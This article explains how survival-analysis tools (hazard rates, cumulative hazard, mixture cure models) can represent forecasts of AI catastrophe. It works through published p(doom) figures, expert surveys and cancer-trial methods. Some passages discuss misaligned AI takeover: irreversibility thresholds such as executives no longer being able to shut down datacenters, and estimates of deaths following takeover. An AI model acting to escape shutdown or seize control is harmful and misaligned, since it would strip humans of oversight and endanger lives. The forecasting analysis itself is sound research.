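# Representing AI catastrophe timelines with hazard functions and a probability of never

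## What a forecast of catastrophe has to specify

Researchers use "AI catastrophe" to mean an event in which artificial intelligence kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes control of the world from humans. No such event has happened, so there are no past cases to count, but people who work on AI still estimate its probability. Many of them call this estimate their p(doom), which *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

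Such forecasts use the mathematics of survival analysis, the branch of statistics for the time until an event. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, date its beginning to John Graunt's life table of 1662. Doctors now use it to study the time from treatment to relapse, and engineers use it to study the time until a machine part fails. A life table summarises the deaths of many people, whereas a forecast of AI catastrophe records what one person or group believes about a single future. The same formulas apply, but there are no past AI catastrophes to fit them to.

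### Probability and horizon

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems behave in line with human goals), publicly agreed and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reprinted both posts. Hubinger specified an event (the death of all humans), a probability (more than 10%) and a horizon (ten years, so September 2036).

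A week later, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but then restated it a few lines down as a greater than 10% chance that AI "will destroy us by 2030." The slip may have come from Coxon's "end of the decade," which does mean roughly 2030. Other outlets also blurred the date. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) uses "within the decade" under the headline and "within the next decade" in the article. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives no time horizon.

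If the hazard rate is constant, moving the deadline from ten years away to the end of 2030 more than doubles the rate implied by a 10% probability of catastrophe. With a rate of h per year, the probability of no catastrophe in ten years is exp(−10h). Setting this to 0.90 gives h = −ln(0.90)/10 = 0.1054/10 = 0.0105, or about 1.05% a year. Mid-September 2026 to the end of 2030 is 4.3 years, so the same calculation gives 0.1054/4.3 = 0.0245, or about 2.5% a year. Neither rate comes from Hubinger or Shendruk; both follow from the assumption of a constant hazard rate.

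The restated version, 10% by 2030, raises the yearly hazard rate from 1.05% to 2.45%, which comes to 1 − exp(−0.245) = 22% over the full ten years. Hubinger's 10% over ten years, at a constant rate, gives only 1 − exp(−0.0105 × 4.3) = 4.4% by the end of 2030. (If "by 2030" means the start of that year, the period is 3.3 years and the restated rate is 3.2%.) Hubinger wrote "more than 10%," so the average rate is at least 1.05%, and a forecaster may well expect the danger to be concentrated early or late in the decade.

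Shendruk's main complaint, however, is that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign," with no data behind it. According to Scribner, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has given a figure of 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. They are right that there is no record from which to calculate a rate, and no formula turns a guess into a measurement. But a guess of 10% by 2030 is still different from a guess of 10% by 2036, and Shendruk gave readers the wrong one.

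A warning from Paul Christiano has the opposite gap, giving a clear time horizon but no numerical probability. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In November, opening a lecture series in Toronto, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," as reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). Some people would call a 5% chance of such a disaster high, while others would keep the word for 60%. With a constant hazard rate over three years, 5% corresponds to 1.7% a year and 60% to 31% a year, an eighteenfold difference.

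According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano said in the lecture that takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. Christiano hoped that the true figure was lower, because governments might slow development down, and added that "much of the risk is further out." A week later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano estimated "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year."

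Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, put the one-year figure next to the "high risk" within three years. The two are compatible, but only a reader who knows the conditions attached to each can tell. A 50% risk over three years at a constant rate means a first-year probability of 1 − 0.5^(1/3) = 21%, twice the 10% that Christiano gave Patel. But the 50% assumes development at full speed, while the 10% allows for some slowing, and Christiano told Patel that the one-year risk at full speed was "significantly more" than 10%. The first year should also get less than an equal share if much of the three-year risk lies further out. Two months earlier, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, had quoted Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term," a warning that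 has neither a number nor a date and so is compatible with almost any forecast.

Most p(doom) figures don't come with a date. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) includes several, such as the 25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in 2025 of things going "really, really badly." If he meant within ten years, the constant hazard rate is −ln(0.75)/10 = 0.2877/10, or 2.9% a year. If he meant by 2100, which is about 75 years, the rate is 0.2877/75, or 0.4% a year. If he meant ever, the figure doesn't determine a yearly rate.

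Some forecasts start their horizon at a milestone instead of today. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* cites an older guess by Christiano of a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. Converting that guess to calendar dates also requires a forecast of when such AI will arrive.

### Survival, hazard and cumulative hazard

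Six terms are enough to keep these statements apart. Measure time t in years from today.

- The horizon probability is the probability that the event happens by a stated date.
- The eventual probability is the probability that the event ever happens, with no end date.
- The never share is one minus the eventual probability: the probability that the event never happens.
- The survival function, S(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. The horizon probability for that date is 1 − S(t).
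- The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet.
- The cumulative hazard, H(t), is the hazard rate added up from now to time t.

A single equation ties the last three together. In a very short stretch of time dt, the survival function drops by the hazard rate times whatever survival is left, so dS = −h(t)S(t)dt. Dividing by S(t) gives d(ln S) = −h(t)dt. Adding this up from today, when S = 1 and ln S = 0, gives ln S(t) = −H(t), or

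S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

Belzile and colleagues state the same relation as −log S(t) = H(t). When the hazard rate h is constant, H(t) = ht, which gives the conversions used above. A probability P over a horizon of t years corresponds to a rate of h = −ln(1 − P)/t. Equivalently, P = 1 − exp(−ht).

With hazards that change from year to year, the curve takes one multiplication per year. The yearly chances in this table are invented.

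| Year | Chance in that year, if it has not happened before | S at the end of the year | Horizon probability | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 × 0.99 = 0.990 | 1.0% | 0.010 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.990 × 0.98 = 0.970 | 3.0% | 0.030 |
| 3 | 4% | 0.970 × 0.96 = 0.931 | 6.9% | 0.071 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.931 × 0.96 = 0.894 | 10.6% | 0.112 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.894 × 0.98 = 0.876 | 12.4% | 0.132 |

The five yearly chances sum to 13%, but the five-year probability is 12.4% because each later year's chance applies only if the event has not already happened. For the same reason, year 4 contributes less than year 3 (3.7 percentage points against 3.9), although the chance in each is 4%. We can check the result using the last column: exp(−0.132) = 0.876, which is 1 − 0.124.

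That column adds up −ln(1 − q) for each yearly chance q, rather than q itself. For 4%, this is 0.0408. A yearly probability is the chance that the event happens at some point during the year. A hazard rate applies at each instant to the remaining probability of survival, which shrinks over the year, so the rate has to be higher than the yearly probability it produces. For small q the gap is only about q²/2, and Belzile and colleagues note that one may then use q in place of −ln(1 − q). Hubinger's 10% over ten years works out at a hazard rate of 1.054% a year and a yearly probability of 1.048%. For Christiano's coin flip, the gap is larger, with a hazard rate of 23.1% and a yearly probability of 20.6%. A 50% yearly chance needs a hazard rate of 69% a year, and a 90% chance needs one of 230%, which is possible because a hazard rate is measured per unit of time and is not itself a probability.

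A low monthly rate can also add up to a high total risk. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, which models AI progress, raises the idea of legally requiring each company to keep its existential risk below 1% per month. One company at that limit for a year would run a total risk of 1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%. Three companies at the limit for 18 months would run a combined risk of 1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%, if their risks are independent. The group derived the monthly limit from a worked example with a similar total, a 40% chance of irreversible takeover.

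### When the event may never happen

S(t) cannot rise over time, and the level it approaches as t goes to infinity is the never share. By the equation above, that level is exp(−H), where H is now the total hazard over all future time. The never share is therefore positive exactly when H is finite. If H is infinite, the never share is zero and the event is certain to happen eventually.

A constant hazard, however low, adds up without limit over time, so the event eventually becomes certain. If the 1.05% annual hazard from Hubinger's statement continued past its ten-year horizon, the cumulative probability would reach 1 − 0.9^10 = 65% within a century and eventually approach 100%, which Hubinger did not predict. Human mortality at extreme ages follows the same pattern. Belzile and colleagues found that remaining lifespan after age 109 fits an exponential distribution, meaning that the hazard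 of death stops rising. This implies no fixed maximum age, but everyone still dies eventually. A constant rate is therefore useful for comparing two statements over a fixed period but a poor guide to anything beyond it.

The probability of never is positive only if the hazard falls fast enough. A hazard that starts at 2% a year and halves every decade never reaches zero, but its total over all time is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + … = 0.4, so the probability of never is exp(−0.4) ≈ 67%. A second hazard also starts at 2% a year but falls more slowly, to half its initial value after ten years, a third after twenty and a quarter after thirty. Its cumulative hazard after t years is 0.2 × ln(1 + t/10), which grows very slowly but without limit. The probability of never is therefore zero, even though there is still a 40% chance that the event has not happened after a thousand years.

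When the total cumulative hazard is finite, there is some probability that the catastrophe never happens. Belzile and colleagues call this the "cure fraction," a term for long-term survival. A forecaster can derive it from the hazard, as in the halving example, or set it directly, as a mixture cure model does. Either way, the probability that the catastrophe ever happens determines the total cumulative hazard. If Amodei's 25% is read as that probability, the total is 0.288. A forecaster who assigns 0.105 of it to the first ten years, equivalent to a 10% probability of catastrophe in that period, has about 0.18 left for all later years.

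### Which event

Hubinger's 10% and Christiano's even odds refer to different events as well as different horizons. Hubinger wrote about the death of all humans. Christiano, in the lecture that Wells reported, meant a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after such a takeover, but his definition doesn't require any deaths.

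An AI takeover has no obvious date, since it would probably happen in many steps, each giving the AI more power. The AI Futures Project lists some possible thresholds for when it becomes irreversible. Two early ones are when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own datacenter and when the US government can no longer shut down the leading AI companies. A late one is when more than a billion people are dead. Anyone could verify the late threshold, but the world may cross it long after governments have lost the power to do anything. The group prefers the early thresholds but concedes that they are vague and harder to agree on.

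The choice of threshold can greatly change the probability for a given horizon, even when the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. Suppose an early threshold has a 50% chance of being crossed within three years, which matches Christiano's full-speed odds, and that the hazard rate is constant. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that a billion deaths always follow exactly two years after the crossing. The deaths then occur within the three years only if the threshold is crossed in the first year, which has a probability of 21%. The same forecaster would therefore give either 50% or 21% for the next three years, depending on which threshold the question uses.

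Extinction can come long after a takeover. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that if misaligned AI systems take over, about half of the people then living die in expectation and human extinction is about 25% likely. A footnote defines this as extinction caused by the takeover, with the last human dying within 300 years. Greenblatt attributes the largest part of the extinction risk, 15%, to industrial expansion that makes the planet uninhabitable as a by-product, and about 5% to killing as a means of seizing or keeping power.

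Multiplying that 25% by Christiano's 50% gives 12.5%, ignoring slight differences in how the two word their definitions of takeover. This is the probability of a takeover by November 2029 that leads to extinction by 2329. It is close to Hubinger's "more than 10%," but how much of it falls before 2036 depends on the delay between takeover and extinction, which neither figure specifies. The 25% is also open to dispute. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and speculative, and they rest on a guess of about 85% that such AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. A commenter under the post put the chance of the AI caring even a little at no more than 10–15%, which would bring the probability of extinction much closer to that of takeover.

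Surveys often use a lower bar, the death of a tenth of humanity. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, asked 169 experts and forecasters about threats to humanity up to 2100. It defined an AI catastrophe as AI killing at least 10% of the population within a five-year period. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that the median expert gave this a 12% chance and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) gave it 2%. For extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.4%. A headline could therefore report the same experts' forecast as 12% or 3%, depending on the definition. The five-year window also matters. If AI killed 1% of the population each year for thirty years, about a quarter of humanity would die, but this would not meet the definition.

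Sudden extinction includes the death of 10% of people, so by any given date it cannot be the more likely of the two. Neither takeover nor mass death includes the other. AI systems could take control and leave most people alive, and Axios lists a route to disaster in which people use AI to design biological weapons and no AI takes control. To turn a takeover forecast into an extinction forecast, a forecaster has to estimate how often takeover ends in extinction and how long that takes, then add the probability of extinction without takeover.

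## A separate probability that it never happens

A mixture cure model, which sets the never share directly, combines it with a separate distribution of dates for the case in which the catastrophe does happen. Statisticians write it as

S(t) = c + (1 − c)S_u(t).

Here c is the probability that the event never happens, and S_u(t) is the survival function assuming that it eventually does (u stands for "uncured"). S_u(t) starts at 1 and falls to 0, so S(t) starts at 1 and levels off at c.

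Stoltenberg (2020), in *The Standard Cure Model with a Linear Hazard*, derives the formula from a single random draw that is 1 with probability 1 − c and 0 with probability c. If the draw is 1, the hazard rate is h_u(t), and the probability that the event hasn't happened by time t is S_u(t). If the draw is 0, the hazard rate is always zero and that probability is 1. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives c × 1 + (1 − c) × S_u(t).

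The overall hazard rate takes one more step. In a short stretch of time dt, the event happens with probability (1 − c)h_u(t)S_u(t)dt: it has to be coming at all, it must not have come yet, and it has to come now. A hazard rate applies only if the event has not happened, so we divide by S(t):

h(t) = h_u(t) × w(t), where w(t) = (1 − c)S_u(t)/S(t).

The weight w(t) is the probability that the event is still to come, given that it has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 − c and falls to zero over time, because S_u(t) falls to zero while S(t) never drops below c. If h_u is constant, the overall hazard rate also falls to zero.

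If we read Dario Amodei's 25% as the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, then c = 0.75. Suppose, for illustration, that if a catastrophe is going to happen, its hazard rate is a constant 5% a year.

| Years from now | S_u | S | Probability that it is still to come | Overall hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 25.0% | 1.25% |
| 10 | 0.607 | 0.902 | 16.8% | 0.84% |
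| 20 | 0.368 | 0.842 | 10.9% | 0.55% |
| 50 | 0.082 | 0.771 | 2.7% | 0.13% |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.752 | 0.2% | 0.01% |

At year 20, for instance, the probability that the catastrophe has not yet happened is S = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.368 = 0.842. If it has not happened by then, the probability that it is still to come is 0.25 × 0.368/0.842 = 10.9%, so the overall hazard is 5% × 0.109 = 0.55% per year.

The overall rate falls by more than half in twenty years, although nothing in the example becomes safer. If the catastrophe is coming, the danger is 5% a year in year 100, just as in year 1. The overall rate falls only because each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that none is coming. A forecaster who expects safety research to reduce the danger each year could publish the same curve, so readers can't tell from the curve alone which explanation the forecaster believes.

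### What "cured" means

The model comes from cancer research. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, trace it to a 1949 paper by J. W. Boag, who collected the records of treated patients from several English centres. Boag noticed that the survival times of those who died of their cancer fitted a lognormal curve well, meaning that the logarithms of those times roughly followed a bell curve. But if doctors treated most patients early, a large group would still be alive and free of symptoms ten years later. Boag therefore modelled a proportion of patients as permanently cured and the survival times of the rest as lognormal.

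Maller and colleagues estimate a cured share of 30% for Boag's 121 women with breast cancer, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 48%. Deaths had almost stopped by 90 months after diagnosis, but one woman died at about 120 months, so the lull of two and a half years did not mean that all the remaining women were cured.

*Cure models in survival analysis* (Amico and Van Keilegom, 2017) describes the next steps. In 1952 Berkson and Gage gave the uncured patients an exponential survival curve, which has the constant hazard rate used in the table above. In 1977 Farewell let patients' characteristics affect the probability of cure, and in 1982 let them also affect when uncured patients relapse. The model could then represent a treatment that changes whether a patient relapses, when, or both. In the same way, a forecaster of AI catastrophe can say that an international pause would delay the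 catastrophe without making it less likely to ever happen, or that better alignment techniques would make it less likely without changing when it would happen if it did.

Other fields use the same model under other names. Economists studying how long unemployed people take to find work call it a split population model, because some people never find a job. Engineers use the term "limited-failure population" when some machines never break down.

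Doctors use "never" as an approximation. Everyone eventually dies, so no patient is immune in a study that counts deaths from any cause. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) interprets the cured share as the proportion of patients whose hazard eventually becomes negligible. Forecasters of AI catastrophe can likewise treat a negligible hazard as "never" for practical purposes. If the hazard stayed at one in a million per year, the event would eventually be certain, but its probability over a thousand years would be only 1 − exp(−0.001), or about 0.1%.

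Applying c to a single future is harder than applying it to many patients. In a trial, c is a proportion (about 30 of every 100 women), but for a single future it can only be a degree of belief. The catastrophe would rule out "never" if it happened, but however long it has not happened, it could still happen later.

Any forecast with a never share c between 0 and 1 fits the formula, because rearranging gives S_u(t) = (S(t) − c)/(1 − c). Using it for AI therefore doesn't require believing that the outcome is already fixed, as it is for a cancer patient who either has or has not been cured by the end of treatment, even if nobody can tell which. Take the hazard from the previous section that starts at 2% a year and halves every decade. Its never share is 67%, and its survival function after ten years is exp(−0.2) = 0.819. So S_u = (0.819 − 0.670)/0.330 = 0.45, which means that if the event ever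 happens, there is a 55% chance that it happens in the first decade.

### AGI before 2100

Experts have given a forecast in almost this form, though for the arrival of advanced AI rather than a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues set it up because public arguments about AI rarely produce forecasts precise enough to prove wrong (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel has 339 experts, including AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, who answer questions every month. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

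The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this to happen, if it does.

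The median expert gave an 80% chance that it ever happens. If it does happen, the experts' medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The last column gives the overall probabilities, which we calculated from the institute's figures by multiplying each of these chances by 0.80.

| Year | Probability by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability by then |
|---|---|---|
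| 2039 | 25% | 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The conditional median is 2050, but the overall probability by then is only 40%. The overall median is the year in which the last column reaches 50%, which requires a conditional probability of 0.50/0.80 = 62.5%. This is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation gives about 2057. The institute's heading includes the phrase "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" without the condition, which appears in the text below. Someone who read only the heading would think the odds reach 50% by 2050, about seven years too early.

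Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a conditional median of 2047. Their overall probability by 2047 is therefore also 40%, and their overall median is later than 2047.

Multiplying the medians treats them as one typical expert's answers. That works if the panelists who are most confident of AGI also expect it soonest, but otherwise the result can be inaccurate. Suppose three panelists put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the probability that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 10%, 50% and 80%. Their overall probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 9.5%, 40% and 32%. The median of these is 32%, while multiplying the medians gives 40%.

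The gap between the overall median date and the median date assuming the catastrophe happens widens as the probability of never rises. If the catastrophe has an 80% chance of ever happening, the overall median is the date when the conditional probability that it has happened reaches 62.5%. If the chance is 60%, it is the date when that conditional probability reaches 83%. Below 50%, there is no overall median, because the probability of catastrophe never reaches 50%. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 25% chance of ever happening can therefore have a median date only for the case in which it happens, and a publication that prints the date without that condition makes the catastrophe sound more likely than not.

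The remaining 20% in the LEAP forecast covers both AGI after 2100 and no AGI ever, so it is also not a never share. In the table, the probability that AGI has not arrived halves in 35 years, from 40% in 2065 to 20% in 2100. If it keeps halving at that pace, it falls to 10% in 2135 and eventually approaches zero, so the never share is zero. If AGI comes either this century or not at all, the never share is 20%. The panel's answers are compatible with any never share from zero to 20%.

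The AGI question also depended on the panel's opinion, because it asked for the probability that a majority of panelists would call a system AGI. Most of them might refuse to do so for years after a system met the definition, or might accept one that fell short of it. In an earlier wave, the institute had asked experts what share of the panel would choose a given description of AI in 2030, then reported the answers as plain probabilities. It reworded the result after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI in 2030 most closely matches the "rapid" scenario.

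The forecast dates may already be outdated. In the same wave, experts forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

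### Fitting a curve that must reach 100%

LEAP asked separately whether AGI would come and when. Many surveys ask only about dates, and analysts then fit a curve that has to reach 100%. For example, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For each milestone, half of the respondents gave probabilities for three fixed numbers of years, and the other half gave the number of years until the probability would be 10%, 50% and 90%. Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Earlier analysts had fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, but the respondents never saw these curves. A gamma distribution eventually reaches 100%, whatever its two parameters, shape and scale.

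Full automation of labor means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Many of the researchers surveyed doubted that it was near, and their median answers were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve with shape 2 and a scale of 94 years closely fits a researcher who gave exactly these answers. Its probability by year t is 1 − (1 + t/94)exp(−t/94), which is 0.5% at 10 years, 2% at 20 and 10% at 50. The same formula gives 50% by year 158 and 90% by year 366, but the researcher said nothing about those years and may think that full automation will probably never happen.

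A mixture cure model with an 80% probability that the catastrophe never happens fits the same answers. For the other 20%, the timing curve must reach 10% by year 20 and 50% by year 50, since 0.2 × 0.10 = 2% and 0.2 × 0.50 = 10%. A gamma curve with a shape parameter just under 3 does this. The overall probability levels off at 20%. By year 366 the two models differ by 70 percentage points, although both match what the researcher said about the first fifty years.

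Adamczewski found real cases in which the fitted curve contradicted the answers. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the gamma curve gave it 99.98%, shrinking the respondent's doubt from 10% to 0.02%. This was partly because the fitting rule minimised the squared error in probability. An error of five percentage points counts the same near 99% as near 50%, so a curve could miss most of the doubt at the top of the range and still fit well by that measure.

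Some respondents seem to have wanted a way to answer "never." For full automation, the median wait for a 10% probability was 40 years, but the mean was about 508,000 years, so a few people must have entered enormous numbers. A respondent who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it never happens cannot truthfully say when the probability will reach 90%.

The earlier analysis averaged the gamma curves, and the resulting cumulative probability of full automation reached 80% in 2843. The average had to reach 80% eventually because every curve in it approaches 100%. If respondents give an average probability of more than 20% to full automation never happening, the cumulative probability will always stay below 80%.

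Adamczewski found that replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three answers makes little difference to the combined forecast. The poor fits affect individual forecasts more than the combined one. But this comparison could not detect a missing probability of never, because none of the questions asked for one.

Medical researchers can test the effect of ignoring cures by simulating patients whose true status they know. Amico and Van Keilegom generated 250 datasets of 300 patients each, with 32% cured, and analysed them with a standard survival model and with a cure model. The standard model gave badly biased estimates of how patients' characteristics affected their risk, while the cure model's estimates were close to the truth.

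### Telling "never" from "not yet"

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available information allows only one value for it. Anyone who had the whole survival curve out to infinity could read off the never share. Whether a formula allows only one split into c and S_u is a purely mathematical question. Li, Taylor and Sy (2001) found that the standard cure model allows only one split, except when a patient characteristic affects the probability of cure in some arbitrary way and the timing for the uncured doesn't depend on any characteristic. *Identifiability of cure models revisited* (Hanin and Huang, 2014) extended such results to larger classes of models and corrected some earlier misconceptions.

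The never share is hard to estimate mainly because real studies end at some time T. Suppose we know S(t) perfectly up to T and nothing after it. For any never share c′ between 0 and S(T), as long as it is below 1, S_u(t) = (S(t) − c′)/(1 − c′) is a valid survival curve up to T and can fall to zero afterwards in any way. All these never shares therefore fit the data equally well. To narrow the range, the study has to continue until almost everyone who is going to have the event has had it. Maller and Zhou formalized this requirement in the 1990s as a condition that statisticians call sufficient follow-up.

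Mudunkotuwa and colleagues analysed a trial that followed 261 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia for up to 7.3 years, counting a death, a relapse or a failure of the initial treatment as the event. The last event came at 4.6 years, after which the survival curve stayed flat, and they estimated from their model that 32% of patients were cured. When they cut the same data off at one year, the curve was still falling. Their fitted timing curve for the uncured is exp(−(t/0.7535)^0.8046), with t in years, which is 0.285 at one year. The survival function at one year is therefore 0.322 + 0.678 × 0.285 = 0.515. If the trial had ended then, any cured share from 0 to 51.5% would have fitted the data, and a doctor who declared cured all the patients who had not had an event would have been wrong about 38% of them.

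*A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) warns that with short follow-up, the estimated cured share may be too high. In a trial with 48 transplant patients, Mudunkotuwa and colleagues found that a cure model seemed appropriate when they used only the first year of follow-up, but they found little sign of a cured group when they used the full 1.6 years.

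Even with short follow-up, an analyst can estimate the probability that the event never happens by assuming a particular shape for the timing curve, such as a gamma distribution, but the estimate then depends heavily on that assumption. Maller and colleagues describe the usual symptom as a nearly flat likelihood. The likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the observed data, and if it is nearly flat, very different values for the probability of never fit the data almost equally well. Farewell (1986) recommended examining the likelihood for this reason in *Mixture models in survival analysis*.

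For AI catastrophe, the only data are that the event has not happened yet, and the model gives this a probability of c + (1 − c)S_u(T). Suppose that some years ago a forecaster thought a catastrophe, if it was ever coming, had a 10% chance of coming by now. Then S_u(T) = 0.9, and the likelihood is 0.9 + 0.1c, which rises from 0.9 if the catastrophe is certain to come (c = 0) to 1.0 if it is certain never to come (c = 1). The years without a catastrophe therefore favour "never" over "certain to come" by a factor of only 1.11. For a factor of 20, S_u(T) would have to fall to 0.05, which means that the dates already past would have to include 95% of the forecaster's probability for when the catastrophe comes, if it ever does. This could happen fairly soon for a forecaster who expects the catastrophe within five years, if at all, but not within a lifetime for one who spreads the dates over two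 centuries.

The forecaster also has to supply S_u, which describes the timing of a catastrophe if one ever happens. Leukaemia researchers could estimate S_u because they saw when 174 patients had the event and could compare them with the 87 who had not. The forecaster has only one future and no events to observe, so both the probability of never and S_u are judgements, and the data can only adjust how they combine.

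Medical statisticians, too, rely on judgment as well as data for the cured share. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues recommend first asking clinicians whether a cure is plausible, and only then looking at the curves. In their leukaemia example, doctors typically regard patients who survive five years as cured. A forecaster of AI catastrophe needs similar reasons to think it may never happen, such as a danger that fades as safety methods improve or another outcome that rules the catastrophe out. Other people can dispute those reasons, but they have much less to dispute if the never share is zero only because someone fitted a gamma curve.

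Maller and colleagues argue that allowing for cures when there are none does little harm, apart from some risk of overfitting in small samples, but that ignoring real cures can lead to badly wrong conclusions. A forecaster can allow for the possibility that catastrophe never happens by stating one more number, its probability, and anyone who believes catastrophe is certain to come eventually can set that number to zero.

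## How the danger changes over time

A mixture cure model sets the probability of never directly. A forecaster can instead describe how the hazard rate changes over time and calculate the probability of never from that. The way the hazard changes can then matter more than its level today. The four invented hazards in this table each give a 10% probability of catastrophe within ten years, the lower limit of Evan Hubinger's forecast, but the probability that the catastrophe ever happens ranges from 15% to 100%.

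| Shape | Hazard rate per year, t years from now | By year 10 | By year 50 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.05% | 10% | 41% | 100% |
| Rising | 0.21% × t | 10% | 93% | 100% |
| Temporary peak | 0.21% × t until year 10, then falling at the same pace to zero in year 20 | 10% | 19% | 19% |
| Fading | 1.67% × exp(−0.1t) | 10% | 15% | 15% |

In every row, the cumulative hazard over the first ten years is −ln(0.90) = 0.105. The rising hazard adds up to 0.0021 × t²/2 by year t, which is 0.105 at year 10 and 2.6 at year 50. The probability of catastrophe within 50 years is then 1 − exp(−2.6) = 93%. A forecaster who gives only the ten-year figure could have any of these curves in mind.

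### Constant and rising hazards

A constant hazard suits a danger whose causes stay the same. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used one for asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes of extinction. At a rate of μ per year, the probability that humanity lasts t years is exp(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 200,000 years, which would have had a probability of about one in a million if μ were 1 in 14,000. They concluded that μ is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.11% per century.

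If the rate changed over time, the same record would limit only its average. A danger that appeared a few years ago barely affects an average over 200,000 years, so humanity's long survival provides almost no evidence about the danger from AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore offer no such guarantee for dangers our ancestors did not face.

Someone who thinks more capable AI is more dangerous needs a hazard that rises, at least for a while. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes two versions of a rising hazard. In the first, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. If AI makes consumption grow exponentially, its logarithm, and therefore the hazard, rises by the same amount each year, as in the second row of the table.

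In the second version, the hazard levels off as consumption grows. It equals m × (1 − exp(−ζ(C − 1))), where C is consumption, m is the hazard's limit and ζ sets how quickly the hazard approaches it. The hazard is zero when C = 1. With ζ = 1, it reaches 63% of its limit when consumption doubles to C = 2, which is 0.63% a year if the limit is 1% a year.

A hazard that levels off still leaves no chance of "never," since it ends up almost constant.

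### A time of perils

The probability that a catastrophe never happens can be positive only if the hazard falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if the danger is high now, we can hope for a long future only if the high danger is temporary. The idea that it is temporary is called the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Carl Sagan made famous. The hypothesis usually covers all threats to civilization, including AI.

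The simplest version has a hazard of p per year for D years and a lower hazard of f per year afterwards. The probability of surviving to year t, for t after D, is then S(t) = exp(−pD − f(t − D)). If p is 1% a year, D is 50 years and f is zero, the probability that the catastrophe never happens is exp(−0.5), or about 61%.

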